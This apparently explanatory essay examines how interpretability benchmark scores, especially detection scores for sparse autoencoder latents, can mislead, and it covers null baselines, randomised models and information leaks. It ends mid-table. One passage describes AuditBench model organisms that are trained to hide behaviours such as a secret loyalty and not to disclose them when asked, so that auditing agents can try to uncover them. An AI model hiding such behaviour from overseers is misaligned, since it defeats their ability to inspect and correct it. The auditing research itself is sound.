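# Validity threats to interpretability benchmarks: how to find out whether a high score means a good explanation

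## What an interpretability benchmark is and what makes its score valid

Interpretability research studies what a trained machine-learning model has learned and why it behaves as it does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, starts from the fact that developers specify how a neural network learns but not what it learns. Researchers therefore build methods that explain models after training. An explanation can be a passage with the important words highlighted, a sentence about one internal unit, or a diagram of the components that carry out a task. An interpretability benchmark is a standard test that scores these methods so that people can compare them.

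Every benchmark of this kind has four parts. The *target model* is the model whose behaviour or internals are to be explained. The *explainer* is the method, person or AI system that produces the explanation. The *scorer*, which may be a formula, a group of people or another language model, turns the explanation into a number. The *answer key* is the reference explanation or known mechanism with which the scorer compares the explanation. Often no answer key is available, and the benchmark relies on a substitute measurement that should come out well if the explanation is good.

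### One item from start to finish

A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and updates the list layer by layer. These intermediate numbers are the model's activations. Reading them one at a time rarely works, because a single unit often responds to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller-purpose network that rewrites the activations in a form people can hope to read. In its basic version it computes

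$$h = \text{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

where $x$ is the activation vector, $\hat{x}$ is its reconstruction, and $h$ is a much longer list in which almost every entry is zero. ReLU sets negative values to zero, and the $W$ and $b$ terms are learned weights. Each entry of $h$ is a *latent*. Training minimises $\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|h\|_1$: the first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises activity in the latents. No term in that objective concerns meaning, so whether a given latent matches a concept that people can name is a separate question. There are also a great many latents to ask it about. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 16 million of them on activations from GPT-4. Nobody is going to describe those by hand.

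The *detection score* automates both writing the descriptions and grading them. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure as follows.

1. Collect activating texts. They pass 10 million tokens of text through the target model and record where each latent is active.
2. Write a description. A language model, the explainer, receives 40 snippets of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked. For one latent the snippets included "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat", and the explainer answered that the latent responds to words for movement or change, often a return or reversal.
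3. Classify held-out texts. A scorer, also a language model, receives the description and a new set of unmarked snippets, and judges for each one whether the latent is active on it. The main experiments used 100 activating snippets per latent, ten from each tenth of the range of activity, and 100 non-activating ones.
4. Compute accuracy. The scorer's verdicts go up against the record from step 1.

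The record of activity is the substitute for an answer key here. At no point does anyone write down what the latent really represents.

An accuracy figure means little until the reader knows what guessing would earn. With 100 snippets of each kind, guessing earns 50%. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a widely used suite of tests for SAEs, use a similar procedure with 14 texts per latent, ten drawn at random and four activating. A scorer that answered "no" every time would get ten out of 14, or about 71%. Balanced accuracy removes this bonus by averaging the hit rate on activating texts with the rate of correct rejections on the others:

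$$\text{BA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Pr[\text{yes} \mid \text{activating}] + \Pr[\text{no} \mid \text{non-activating}]\right)$$

Under this formula the scorer that always answers "no" gets 0.5, whatever the mix of texts.

### Other designs

Predicting a latent's activity is one of several benchmark designs. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 362 publications on evaluating explanations and sorted their metrics into 41 groups, so any short list is coarse. Four other designs are common enough to introduce here.

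Feature attribution scores each part of an input by its importance to the output. For example, it might shade the words in a film review that pushed a classifier towards "positive". To test the attribution, the tester deletes the most heavily shaded words, runs the classifier again and records how far its confidence falls. A large fall gives the attribution method a high score.

**Comparing a circuit with the full model.** A circuit is a subset of a model's components, together with the connections between them, that researchers propose as the machinery for a particular task. They disable everything outside it, often by substituting activations from a different input, and see how much of the behaviour survives. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) gives the ratio as

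$$f = \frac{m(\mathcal{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\mathcal{N}) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ measures performance on the task, $\mathcal{N}$ is the full model, $\mathcal{C}$ is the circuit alone and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component disabled. Suppose the full model favours the right answer by 4.0 units, the circuit by 3.3 and the disabled model by 0.5. Then $f = 2.8/3.5 = 0.8$. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that find circuits, measures $f$ at many circuit sizes and reports two areas. The area under the curve rewards circuits that perform the task well. The area between the curve and 1 captures how far the circuits depart from the full model, and the best value is zero, which, in the account of *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), means that circuit and model prefer the correct answer equally strongly.

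A verbaliser is a language model that turns another model's activations into words. To test one, an evaluator inserts activations from the target model and adds a question. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) uses items such as United States, currency, dollar. The target model processes text about the United States, the verbaliser gets the resulting activations and a question about the currency, and the answer counts as correct if "dollar" appears anywhere in a short output. The answer key contains facts about the world but no record of what the target model computed. Li and colleagues want verbalisers to convey *privileged* information, meaning information available from a model's internals but not from prompting it.

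**Auditing a model with a planted behaviour.** A model organism is a model that researchers have trained to have a specific hidden behaviour or rule. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 model organisms, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, that the model does not disclose when asked directly. An investigator agent, an AI system that runs its own tests with a configurable set of tools, then tries to find the behaviour. The builders know the correct answer because they trained the model to have that behaviour.

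### Validity belongs to the conclusion

Strictly, validity is a property of the conclusion someone draws from a benchmark score, not of the benchmark itself. A conclusion is valid to the degree that the evidence supports it. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies this argument-based account to machine learning. On this account, researchers must state the inference they intend, state the conditions under which each step of it holds, and supply evidence that those conditions hold. Frameworks for construct validity, which concerns whether a test measures the property it is meant to measure, organise that work. More general inferences need more evidence.

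Suppose a latent's description gets a balanced accuracy of 0.85. We could draw three conclusions from this score, each stronger than the last. The first is that the description helped this scorer sort these snippets, which nearly restates the number, provided that the scorer used the description at all. The second is that the description tells us when the latent is active in ordinary text, which depends on how the tester chose the snippets. The third is that the latent plays the described role in the model's computation, but a detection score provides little evidence for this. Nor does a low score show that a latent has no describable function. Paulo and colleagues report a latent in Google's Gemma 2 9B with a detection score of only 0.6, yet activating it causes the model to produce words associated with reputation.

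The conclusion drawn from a score can also be too favorable. Suppose a benchmark has 50 latents, each with ten activating and ten non-activating snippets. The builder cut the activating snippets out of long documents, around the point of strongest activity, so they all begin in mid-sentence. The non-activating snippets are complete sentences. An explainer that never looks at the target model writes the same description for all 50 latents: "active on text that starts in the middle of a sentence". Using this description, the scorer sorts all 1,000 snippets correctly, for an accuracy of 100%, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy would still be 100% with a completely different target model if the snippets were cut in the same way. The score is calculated correctly, but it would be a mistake to read it as evidence that the explainer can describe latents.

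A rule that ignores the description can still score highly. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined stored runs for 500 latents of GPT-2 small on Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts latents and their descriptions. The runs use *fuzzing*, a relative of detection in which the scorer sees snippets with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the description. Most of the activating snippets had their strongest activity on the middle token, because the pipeline had cut them that way. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, against 0.838 for the language models that had scored the same runs. Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen had to rebuild them from the pipeline's code. If the marks on the non-activating snippets fall at random, the rule gets 0.880. There is little sign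 that the language models exploited the cue, since they rarely followed it in the few items where it disagreed with the correct answer. The stored scores may well reflect the descriptions, but the scores alone are not enough to confirm this.

A *validity threat* is a possible reason for a high score other than the explanation being good. A *design review* is the process of listing a benchmark's validity threats and testing each one, often by scoring a null baseline, which is an explainer or target model built to contain nothing worth explaining.

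### Reliability is a separate matter

A score is reliable if it stays about the same when someone repeats the measurement and changes only choices that should not matter. A reliable score can still be invalid, as with the mid-sentence explainer above, which gets 100% on every run.

An unreliable score is still a problem, because noise cannot support much of a conclusion. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, study reliability alone and call it a precondition for a validity claim. Their main statistic is the intraclass correlation,

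$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

which is the share of the variance in scores that comes from stable differences between latents. They treat anything below 0.5 as poor. For detection on Pythia-160M, a small open model, the ICC was 0.82 when they only reworded the descriptions. When they drew a fresh random sample of activating examples from the same body of text, it was 0.18. On the larger Apertus-8B the two figures were 0.93 and 0.07. Wording hardly matters, then, but which latents look well explained depends heavily on which examples the draw happened to produce. Averages conceal this kind of instability: across four quite different bodies of text, the mean detection score on Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688.

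### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

*Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects what the target model computes. *Plausibility* is how convincing the explanation looks to people, whether or not it is faithful. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) describes plausibility metrics as tests of whether an explanation seems coherent and reasonable given common-sense expectations. Those expectations are about how the world works, which may differ from what the model has learned.

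Dembinsky and colleagues illustrate the difference with an image classifier that labels a picture "bird" and a heatmap that is meant to show which regions led to that label. A heatmap that covers the bird looks right, but the classifier may have relied on the branch, for example, while the heatmap method simply picks out prominent objects. If the heatmap covers the background instead, a viewer cannot tell whether the heatmap or the classifier is wrong. Inspecting the picture more closely does not settle either case. Barez and colleagues think current papers tend to put too much emphasis on showing that their explanations are understandable and too little on faithfulness, which rewards persuasive explanations.

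Agreement with human raters is therefore limited support for a score's validity. Paulo and colleagues had people rate how well 81 descriptions fitted texts that activated the latent, and they found a rank correlation of 0.59 between these ratings and the detection score. This is decent evidence that the automatic scorer does roughly the job a human rater would do. But neither the raters nor the scorer measured what the target model does with the latent, and Paulo and colleagues class detection as a correlational score.

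Circuit researchers call the ratio $f$ "faithfulness", which can mislead readers because the word also has a more general sense. The ratio is one measurement, made on chosen prompts with one chosen way of disabling components. A value near 1 is evidence of faithfulness in the general sense, but people can dispute how strong that evidence is.

### Why the answer key is usually missing

Capability tests can also have shortcuts and faulty answer keys, but a person can usually check the answers without opening the model, for example by checking a sum or running a program's tests. Whether an explanation of a model is correct depends on the model's internals. Dembinsky and colleagues observe that writing the correct explanation into an answer key would require already knowing the model's reasoning process, and a builder who knew that would have little use for the explainer. Karvonen and colleagues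 describe the same problem for SAEs. Nobody has true labels for a language model's internal features, so researchers optimise sparsity and reconstruction instead, and in the SAEBench results, improving those proxies did not reliably improve practical performance.

There may also be no single correct answer. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal. Researchers can find a direction in a model's activations that steers it towards or away from refusing a request, but other structures in the model may also contribute to refusal. Two explainers could each correctly identify a different one of these structures, and if the answer key listed only one, the other explainer would be scored as wrong.

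Planting a behaviour solves part of this problem, because the builders of a model organism know what they trained into it, though not how the network carries it out. How they plant the behaviour also affects the results. Sheshadri and colleagues found that models trained on synthetic documents were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations of the behaviour. An explainer that does well on planted behaviours could still miss one that arose in ordinary training, where there is no known answer to check the explanation against.

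## Writing down the claim and what each part of the benchmark can see

A reviewer can seldom check an explanation against the truth about the model. The reviewer therefore starts a design review, before running any tests, by writing down what the score should prove, what else could have produced it, and what information each part of the benchmark had.

### From a score to its use

People often start with a loose idea, such as "a good description of a latent", and go straight to a procedure that yields a number. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, describe this as typical of machine learning and argue for writing an explicit definition in between, which they call the systematized concept. For the detection score, it might be "a description from which a reader who has never seen the latent can tell which short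 snippets of web text activate it". This is narrower than the loose idea and leaves out the latent's effect on the model's output.

The chain should then continue up to the decision that someone will base on the score. For example, suppose the descriptions of an SAE's latents have a mean balanced accuracy of 0.85. Someone might infer that the descriptions tell a reader when each latent is active, then that an auditor can search them for latents related to deception, and then that a company can rely on that search when it decides whether to release the model. Each of these inferences can fail even if the others hold.

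Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, offer a method for judging such steps. They first ask whether the claim concerns a *criterion*, something directly measurable, or a *construct*, an abstract property such as reasoning ability. Their worked example is GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. The claim that a system answers such questions accurately requires questions that cover the subject (content validity) and a result that holds in other settings (external validity). Extending the claim to other kinds of scientific question also requires evidence that GPQA accuracy predicts success on them (criterion validity). A claim about general reasoning ability requires evidence that the system isn't just remembering facts, and they think the GPQA evidence leaves this open.

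A detection score of 0.85 could likewise serve as evidence for four claims of rising strength:

1. The description predicts the latent's activity.
2. The description reflects a computation that the model learned.
3. The description helps someone predict the model's behaviour on new inputs.
4. The description helps an auditor find or fix a problem.

The benchmark measures activity directly, so doubts about the activity claim concern coverage and generalisation. Karvonen and colleagues test each latent on only four activating snippets, the two with the strongest activity and two more drawn with a preference for strong activity. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions written from the strongest examples become less accurate as activity weakens, and a test built on strong examples would not detect this. A bigger problem is that activating text is rare, which Paulo and colleagues put at below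 0.01% of the relevant text for each latent. Suppose the scorer is right 85% of the time on both activating and non-activating snippets. In 10,000 ordinary snippets, about one would activate the latent, and the scorer would wrongly flag about 1,500 others. So a score of 0.85 supports the claim that a description helps to separate activating snippets from random ones in an even mixture, but not the stronger claim that it tells a reader when the latent is active.

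The claim about learned computation needs a different kind of evidence. *Circuit Insights* (2025) separates metrics that test whether a description matches the text that activates a latent from output-based metrics, which test whether it captures the latent's causal effect. Paulo and colleagues built an output-based metric. They force a latent to be active while the model writes, then measure how much more likely a scorer finds the description after reading the result. Across latents, this intervention score had a slight negative correlation with the fuzzing score, so a high score on inputs is no reason to expect a high score on effects. The two scores were for different descriptions, one written from inputs and one from effects, so the result does not show that good input descriptions are wrong about effects.

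For the claim about new behaviour, Barez and colleagues give a formula:

$$\text{utility} = \Pr[\text{correct prediction} \mid \text{explanation}] - \Pr[\text{correct prediction} \mid \text{no explanation}]$$

Utility subtracts unaided accuracy, so a description that raises people's accuracy at predicting the model from 80% to 82% has a utility of 0.02, however high its detection score. Barez and colleagues define debugging utility in the same way, but with errors fixed instead of correct predictions, which comes close to the claim about auditors. *Position* (2026), a paper on the foundations of explainability research, argues that researchers often optimise metrics such as faithfulness without checking whether they correlate with usefulness in any application. It proposes validating each automated metric as a stand-in for performance on one specific task. Here that would mean giving auditors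 several sets of descriptions with different detection scores and checking whether the higher-scoring sets lead to more discoveries.

A team doesn't have to establish these claims in order. Salaudeen and colleagues follow a school of psychometrics in which a test that reliably predicts an outcome can be valid for that use, even if nobody agrees on what the test measures. If detection scores predicted success in audits, a team could reasonably use them to choose descriptions for similar audits without settling the question about learned computation. But I expect this support would be fragile, because a team that doesn't know why the score works has little reason to trust it on a new kind of model.

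### Rival reasons for a high score

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that interpretability claims must be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A claim is falsifiable if a targeted test could prove it wrong. They imagine a translation model trained on text where all the doctors are men and no other men appear. One neuron makes the model choose the masculine form in Spanish. If the neuron responds to doctors, the model is inferring gender from profession, a bias it doesn't have if the neuron responds to men. Both descriptions fit all of the training text, so both would get a perfect score on a detection test that drew its snippets from that text. Telling them apart requires text unlike the training text, such as a sentence about a female doctor.

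The same discipline applies to the score. For each rival reason, the reviewer states before any test which result would confirm it.

| Rival reason for a high score | Result that would confirm it |
|---|---|
| The scorer finds the answers without using the description | Descriptions swapped between latents score almost as well as the right ones |
| The format of the snippets gives the answer away | The scorer follows the format on items where format and correct answer disagree |
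| The description captures patterns in the text that owe nothing to the model's training | A target model with random weights earns a similar score |
| Nobody needed to look inside the model | An explainer with black-box access does as well as one with white-box access |
| The wording passes the label to the scorer | The score falls sharply when someone rewrites the description with the same meaning |
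| The tester's own edits to inputs or activations cause the effect | The ranking of explainers changes when the tester edits in a different way |
| The answer key is wrong | An independent check overturns the key on items that the explainer passed |
| The developers tuned the explainer to the metric | Its lead disappears on new items or under a second metric |

The row on edits matters for deletion tests and circuit benchmarks, and has no bearing on a detection score.

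Words like "almost" and "similar" need numbers. Dembinsky and colleagues found that few explanation metrics come with a threshold for what counts as good, so the reviewer usually has to set one. If the real score is 0.85 and guessing scores 0.50, a team might decide that a mean of 0.75 or more for swapped descriptions will count as confirmation. Setting the threshold before seeing the result keeps the team from adjusting it to fit a score such as 0.74. The threshold also has to allow for noise. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, reran SAEBench's description score five times on one SAE and calculated that two single runs must differ by at least 0.016 before the difference is reliable.

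The confirming result should also show whether the scorer uses the route, not just that the route exists. Chen's middle-token rule proved that a route existed, but there was little evidence that the language models used it.

Chanin's audit shows the value of stating in advance what properties a good SAE metric should have. For example, scores should rise as an SAE trains and should track true quality wherever that is known. Two SAEBench metrics, which remove latents and measure the effect on simple classifiers, fell during training when the tester removed 500 latents. Taken at face value, those scores would mean that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. Chanin could not check the description score against true quality, because the synthetic model used for that check has known features but no natural-language concepts to describe. Chanin also warns that an arbitrary function of the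 latents could pass the tests of noise and discrimination as long as it was repeatable.

### The information table

Several of these rivals depend on information reaching a part of the benchmark that should not have it. A table of what information each part receives makes such leaks easier to find. The reviewer should fill it in from the prompts and code, because procedures with the same name can differ. For example, Paulo and colleagues show the explainer 40 snippets of 32 tokens, while *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes a SAEBench pipeline with 15 snippets of 21 tokens. The table below covers the SAEBench version. "Open" marks a cell where the information could allow a high score without a good explanation.

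| | Input text | True label | Model output | Activations | Published findings | Scorer weights | Test items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer | 15 snippets (open) | For its own snippets only | No | Marks on active tokens | Possibly, from its training | Yes, if one model fills both roles (open) | No, unless the two sets overlap (open) |
| Scorer | 14 unmarked snippets (open) | No, but four in 14 are always activating (open) | No | No | Possibly, from its training | Its own | All 14 at once (open) |
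| Answer key | The full passage | It is the label | No | One latent's activity | No | No | Determines which snippets count as activating (open) |

The explainer needs to see text, which lets it describe how the snippets look instead of what activates the latent, as the mid-sentence explainer did. The answer key adds to this problem if the pipeline cuts activating snippets differently from the others. Web text is also repetitive, so near-copies of a passage can end up in both the explainer's set and the test set.

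Showing the scorer all the test items together is less obviously a problem. In the SAEBench pipeline, the judge model receives all 14 snippets at once and lists the ones it expects to activate the latent. The four activating snippets are likely to resemble one another, because they all activate the same latent, while the ten random ones mostly will not. A scorer could therefore identify the activating group from only a vague description. Giving scorers deliberately vague descriptions would be a good way to test whether they do this.

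*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* also uses the same judge model to write the description and classify the snippets, so a phrase that tells a human reader little might still influence how the model classifies them. Prior knowledge of published findings is a minor concern here, provided the prompt does not identify the latent, but it would be a major concern in a benchmark that asked an AI agent to rediscover a circuit from a well-known paper.

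Some gaps in the table lower scores. The target model computes a latent's activity from the full passage, but the scorer sees only a short excerpt. Paulo and colleagues expect their pipeline to do badly on latents that depend on longer stretches of text, so a correct description of such a latent may get a low score.

The column for model output contains "no" three times, which means that nothing in the procedure depends on what the target model writes. A reviewer can therefore tell, without running anything, that the score alone cannot support the claims about new behaviour or about auditors.

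### What the validity frameworks leave out

Most work on construct validity in AI concerns tests of capability. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 78.2% defined what they were measuring, 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Their eight-part checklist, which includes defining the phenomenon, controlling for unrelated skills and analysing errors, carries over well to explanations, but their review included only benchmarks of what language models can do. Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025), in *In Benchmarks We Trust ... Or Not?*, note that people can manipulate explainability metrics, but they restrict their survey to benchmarks with a fixed correct label for every text, which explanation benchmarks often lack.

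A capability test evaluates one system, whereas an explanation's score depends on the target model, the explainer and the scorer. Bean and colleagues' advice on contamination covers test material that leaks into training data, but not descriptions that reveal the answer to the scorer. The information table covers that case.

Agreement between measures is also harder to interpret. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats two requirements as central to construct validity: measures of the same thing should agree (convergent validity), and the pattern of agreement should distinguish different things (discriminant validity). Chanin found a mean rank correlation of 0.44 between SAE metrics when the SAEs were very different, and 0.08 when they were similar. To interpret these correlations, we need to know which metrics should agree. *Establishing Construct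 Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues that a construct gets its meaning from a nomological network, a map of its expected relations to other constructs and to observations. Salaudeen and colleagues call such networks vital and say that AI evaluation lacks them. Without one, we can't tell whether the slight negative correlation between fuzzing and intervention scores is a warning or what a good pair of metrics should produce.

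Lee and colleagues' standards are more relevant here because they apply to explanations. They rate four common families of method, and none is clearly all three of falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. SAEs get "maybe", "no" and "maybe", respectively. But meeting these standards would not validate a benchmark score. The explanation "Active on text that starts in the middle of a sentence" is falsifiable, comes out the same on every run and predicts every item in the flawed benchmark, and it fails only when someone cuts the snippets differently.

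### The objection that checklists become formalities

Teams can fill in forms like these without thinking. As Salaudeen and colleagues write, "Validity is not a checklist; it is a process." There are also more recommendations than any team will follow. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) extracted 730 recommended practices from 52 studies of AI evaluation. Reviewers can also disagree about the answers. When Bean and colleagues had a second expert review 46 of the papers in their study, agreement corrected for chance averaged 0.524, where 1 would be perfect. Combining ratings by a fixed rule can also lose information. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), which adapts Salaudeen and colleagues' framework, labels a claim speculative if its evidence is insufficient on any one dimension, and concedes that this can erase differences in the strength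 of positive evidence.

Bean and colleagues recommend publishing the checklist with a reason for every skipped item. That helps, but entries that can turn out to be false are a better protection. An outsider can read the scorer's prompt and find information that, according to the table, the scorer was not given, or rerun the test with swapped descriptions and compare the result with the threshold. Nobody can test a box marked "validity considered" in this way. A team can still leave out the rival reason for a high score that it fears most, so someone with no stake in the result should add to the list before testing begins.

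## Comparing scores with explainers that have nothing to explain

A null baseline is a stricter comparison for a detection score of 0.85 than the 0.50 expected from guessing. It uses the same prompts, scorer and formula as the real evaluation and removes only the ingredient for which the score should be evidence. If the score barely changes, it is poor evidence for that ingredient.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example where beating chance means little. Its title refers to a 2009 brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found responses to human emotions in a dead fish. The AI version passes 300 sentences from film reviews through BERT, an older language model, with random numbers in place of all its trained weights. A simple classifier trained on the activations can still predict, with some success, whether a review is positive. Different words produce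 different activations even in a random network, so the activations carry some information about sentiment that doesn't come from BERT's training.

A reviewer can express the comparison with a null in two ways. One is a p-value. If the real score is $s$ and the reviewer scores $K$ randomised versions, then

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{null scores} \geq s\}}{K+1}$$

A single null run can never give a p-value below 0.5, and reaching 0.05 takes at least 19. But even a tiny advantage will pass this test if the scores are stable enough, so the reviewer also needs to know how much of the score the null reproduces:

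$$r = \frac{b - c}{s - c}$$

Here $b$ is the null's score and $c$ is the score expected from guessing. If the real descriptions score 0.85, the null scores 0.78, and guessing scores 0.50, then $r = 0.28/0.35$, or 80%. Dividing the raw scores would give 92%, because both include the 0.50 expected from guessing.

### What to randomise

A reviewer can put the randomness in the target model, in the labels or in the explainer.

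Adebayo and colleagues (2018) made randomising the target model well known with *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Saliency maps are a kind of feature attribution that highlights the important pixels in a picture. The researchers replaced an image classifier's trained weights with random ones and drew the maps again. With some methods the maps hardly changed, so those maps could reveal little about what the classifier had learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists later reports of the same problem, in which probes, SAEs and circuit discovery produced plausible explanations for random networks.

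Randomising the labels comes from work on probes, small classifiers trained to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's activations. A probe with enough capacity can memorise which words are nouns. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, therefore gave every word a random label that it kept throughout the data. The model cannot have learned labels that the experimenters made up afterwards, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised each word's label. The difference between accuracy on the real task and accuracy on this control task is the probe's *selectivity*. A probe that got 97% on parts of speech and 92% on random labels would have a selectivity of only 5 points, so its 97% would be weak evidence about what the model has learned.

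For a detection benchmark, the equivalent is to shuffle the descriptions between latents. If the right descriptions score 0.85 and the shuffled ones 0.60, then $r$ is 29%, and most of the score depends on matching descriptions to their own latents. Random swaps make an easy test, because a description of French text is obviously wrong for a latent about chess. Swapping between latents with similar descriptions is a harder test, and it shows whether the descriptions contain any useful detail.

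Randomising the explainer means replacing something it learned while leaving the model and the labels unchanged. For an SAE, that could be the directions it uses to rebuild the activations. This tests whether the SAE's training contributed to the score, but not whether the model's training did, because the activations still come from a trained model.

### Target models with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran the target-model version of the test on SAEs. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size they trained SAEs at several layers of the ordinary model and of four altered versions:

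- **Fully re-randomised.** Gaussian noise replaces every weight matrix, with the same mean and variance as the original. This includes the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token on entry.
- **Re-randomised except for the embeddings.** The trained embeddings stay, and noise replaces everything else.
- **Step 0.** This is the model as it was before any training.
- **Noise control.** The weights are the trained ones, but each token's embedding is fresh noise every time it occurs, so the same word never looks the same twice.

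A language model then described 100 latents from each SAE, and Heap and colleagues scored the descriptions mainly by fuzzing, in which the scorer judges marked tokens. They measured the area under the ROC curve, where guessing scores 0.5. On Pythia-6.9B, the curves for the trained model and the randomised models overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. Detection gave similar results, as did the usual measures of reconstruction, on which the randomised models were mostly closer to the trained model than to the control.

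The randomised versions of Pythia-70M scored relatively low, but the gap between trained and randomised versions narrowed in larger models. This fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues (2023), who found that scores of a similar kind separated trained from random one-layer transformers. Heap and colleagues tested models only up to 6.9 billion parameters, so we don't know how the scores would compare on a current frontier model.

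One measurement did separate trained from random. For each latent, Heap and colleagues took the texts that activate it most strongly and worked out what share $p_t$ of its total activity fell on each distinct token $t$. They then computed the entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

which is zero if the latent responds to a single token and grows as its activity spreads over more of them. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. In the randomised models it tended to be lower and did not rise in this way. One latent in the middle of the step-0 model responded to the token "trainers", whether the text was about coaches, medical simulators or shoes. It is easy to describe a latent like that well enough to pass a fuzzing test.

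Entropy cannot replace the score, however, because the noise control had the highest entropy and the worst descriptions. The trained model differed in having some latents with both high entropy and a high score. These latents responded to many different tokens, and a description still predicted them. In the randomised models, scores tended to fall as entropy rose. A benchmark could therefore report scores separately for latents tied to one token and latents that respond to many.

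*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) suggests another way to separate them. It too finds that SAEs trained on a random GPT-2 network can get high detection scores, but their features do not recur when the SAE is retrained from a different random seed. Recurrence is a demanding standard even for a trained model, and is probably better for comparing whole SAEs than for rejecting individual latents. Chanin cites a finding that SAEs differing only in their random seed share only about 30% of their features.

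### Whether a random network has something to explain

One objection to this kind of null, which Heap and colleagues raise themselves, is that a random network still computes something, and an SAE may be describing it correctly. Suppose an input $x$ is a combination of a few active features $z$, so that $x = Dz$ plus noise. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$ plus transformed noise, which changes the directions but leaves the same few features active. Language arguably has this kind of structure before any model processes it, since most words and topics are absent from most sentences.

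Random networks may also add structure of their own. Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through small random networks and found that the outputs were fairly sparse even when the inputs were Gaussian noise. They leave open which of the two effects matters more in a full transformer. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) studied transformers that process chess games and found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues' explanation is that useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, need not be rare in the way that words are.

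I think the objection is right, and it limits which claims the null can refute. "Active on the word 'trainers'" is a true description of the latent in the step-0 model, so a high score for it is correct if the claim is only that descriptions predict activity. But the result does count against the claim that a description reflects a computation the model learned, since the step-0 model had learned nothing.

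### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the target model alone and randomised parts of the SAE. An SAE's encoder decides when each latent is active, and its decoder holds one direction per latent, which the SAE adds to the reconstruction whenever that latent is active. They trained three restricted versions beside each ordinary SAE:

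- **Frozen decoder.** The directions are random and never change. The encoder trains as usual.
- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder's weights are random and never change, so random numbers largely fix which texts activate each latent. The SAE still learns its decoder and the threshold for activity.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The directions start random and may move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

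The main experiments used layer 12 of Google's Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents per SAE and 500 million tokens of training text. In the abstract, the baselines score close to the fully trained SAEs on three tests: 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing.

The interpretability score is a detection score on 200 latents, with 50 activating and 50 non-activating texts for each. Sparse probing takes a concept such as the language of a text, picks the latent whose average activity differs most between examples with and without the concept, and trains a classifier on that latent alone. Causal editing starts from a fact such as "Paris is in France" and replaces the values of some latents for "Paris" with their values for "Tokyo". A good edit changes the model's answer about which country Paris is in to Japan, but doesn't change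 its answer that Parisians speak French. The score averages the edit's success at changing the target fact and at leaving the others unchanged.

Correcting for chance makes the sparse probing result somewhat less dramatic. The classifier faces yes-or-no questions, so guessing earns 0.50, and the baseline's share of the gain is

$$r = \frac{0.69 - 0.50}{0.72 - 0.50} = \frac{0.19}{0.22} \approx 86\%$$

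An SAE with random directions therefore scores about 86% as far above guessing as a fully trained one. The same calculation for interpretability gives 0.37/0.40, or about 93%.

The 86% is uncertain. Over three training runs, the standard deviation was 0.026 for the trained SAE and 0.014 for the frozen one. Shifting the two scores by one standard deviation in opposite directions changes $r$ to about 72% or to more than 100%, depending on which score goes up. The gap of 0.03 is also below the 0.035 that Chanin considers the smallest reliable difference between two single runs of this metric. However, that threshold comes from a different SAE, and Korznikov and colleagues average three runs.

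The comparison in the abstract also combines different baselines. The 0.69 on sparse probing comes from the frozen decoder, and the 0.73 on causal editing comes from the soft-frozen one. The table below gives all three baselines for one type of SAE, BatchTopK, with $r$ in brackets. Explained variance measures reconstruction and is zero for an SAE that always predicts the average activation.

| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
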